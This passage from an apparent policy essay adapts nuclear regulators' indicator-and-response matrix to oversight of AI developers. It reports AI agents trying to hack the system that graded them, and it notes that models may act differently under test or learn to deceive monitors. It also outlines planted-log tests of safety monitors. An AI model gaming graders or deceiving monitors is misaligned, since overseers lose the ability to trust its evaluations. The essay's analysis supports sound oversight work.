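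The NRC also has legal power over the plants it inspects, including the power to shut them down, whereas METR's evaluators are at Anthropic because the company invited them. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) notes that AI companies have not always kept up their safety initiatives. OpenAI announced a unit for controlling highly capable AI in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Voluntary access can still help establish what inspectors need to see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. But the trial matrix would need a law behind it, because the company could otherwise refuse the fixed responses.

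That law would also have to protect the examiners' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) recommends that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, makes such independence harder to demonstrate. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Government examiners would not automatically be more independent. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre have had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The NRC and many bank supervisors fund their work through fees that the law imposes on the companies they oversee. Charging all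 AI developers such fees would at least prevent a company from choosing and paying its own examiner.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a pump, may behave differently if it suspects a test. Plant staff sometimes behave differently when tested too, as they did at Cooper. Amodei describes how agents in OpenAI's July incident tried to hack into the system that graded them. Any indicator that depends on an agent's good behaviour in a test is therefore open to doubt.

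The trial indicators avoid part of this problem by measuring records and monitors instead of the agent. For the planted tests, examiners could copy the log of a real task, insert a harmful step and pass it to the monitor along with ordinary work, so that the monitor would have few clues that it was a test. Agents also write software and may maintain the logging systems, so examiners should take their figures from computing records that the agents cannot edit. These precautions would help protect the measurements but would do less to show that the agent is safe.

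### What carries over without a risk model

Several parts of the reactor process can work without knowing the probability of a disaster. A regulator can decide in advance that a late safety fix will trigger an investigation, even if it cannot calculate how much the delay raised the risk. The threshold may be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone knows it before the result comes in, and officials cannot move it to suit a favoured company.

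Publication does not require a risk model either, though AI companies have better reasons than reactor owners to keep some details secret. A regulator could publish the colour and the response while withholding information that would help competitors or attackers. In its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A public table could include the same disclosures for each colour.

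Without a risk model, it matters more to verify the indicators and inspect what they miss. In 1999 the NRC planned to inspect less wherever an indicator seemed sufficient. An AI regulator has no good basis for doing the same, because nobody has tested whether any of these AI indicators predict serious harm. Inspection should therefore change only when a result is worse than Green.

The NRC's method for screening out small problems does not carry over to AI developers. The NRC can leave thousands of Green findings to licensees because a calculation or screening test shows that each falls below a set level of risk. An examiner who finds an odd but harmless act by an AI agent has no comparable basis for calling it insignificant. Adding up colours across areas is also hard to justify because nothing shows that a White for late fixes is as serious as a White for poor coverage. The trial matrix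 therefore gives each indicator its own response to a White result but, as a policy choice, uses the same response to Yellow for all of them.

### False comfort or another watch list

Opponents of such a matrix can argue that it would be worse than nothing. Davis-Besse was Green on every indicator while acid corroded through its vessel head, even though the NRC had a physical theory of how reactors fail and far better data than an AI regulator would have. An AI developer could report full monitoring, no incidents and no late fixes while its models learned to deceive their monitors. Investors and politicians would see four Green squares, and the company could cite them in court or in a dispute with its own safety staff. The company would shift effort towards the four numbers, and a new danger would have no indicator until after it had done harm. Bennett's warning about predictable reports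 applies especially to AI developers, because their models are good at optimising for a score.

People who hold this view have a serious alternative in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which recommends that the law require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and that regulators closely oversee how they do it. A developer might have to submit a safety case before release. Skilled examiners could then investigate any concern the evidence raised, without waiting for an indicator to cross a threshold.

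The case against relying on judgement is that NRC managers waited years to act on the trouble they saw at Salem and Millstone. AI examiners would face stronger pressure to put off acting, because delaying a model by weeks could use up much of the time in which it is profitable. Bennett accepts that supervision makes regulatory capture worse. Examiners may hope for a well-paid job at the company, or come to share the outlook of the impressive people they meet there every day.

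Judgement without published criteria can also be too harsh, and licensees made that complaint about the watch list in the 1990s. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). A developer in that position does not know what it must fix, and the public cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

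The false-comfort objection applies most strongly to using Green results as evidence of safety, and the watch list is the best argument against letting officials decide case by case whether to respond to a bad result. A regulator could accept both points by adapting the rebuttable presumption that Arthur Andersen's consultants suggested to the NRC. A Yellow result would trigger the prescribed investigation unless a named official published reasons for cancelling it. Examiners who saw trouble while every result was Green could also open an investigation if they put their evidence in writing. NRC inspectors have never fully had this power, which is one reason the agency has struggled to make Column 1 plants address a weak safety culture.
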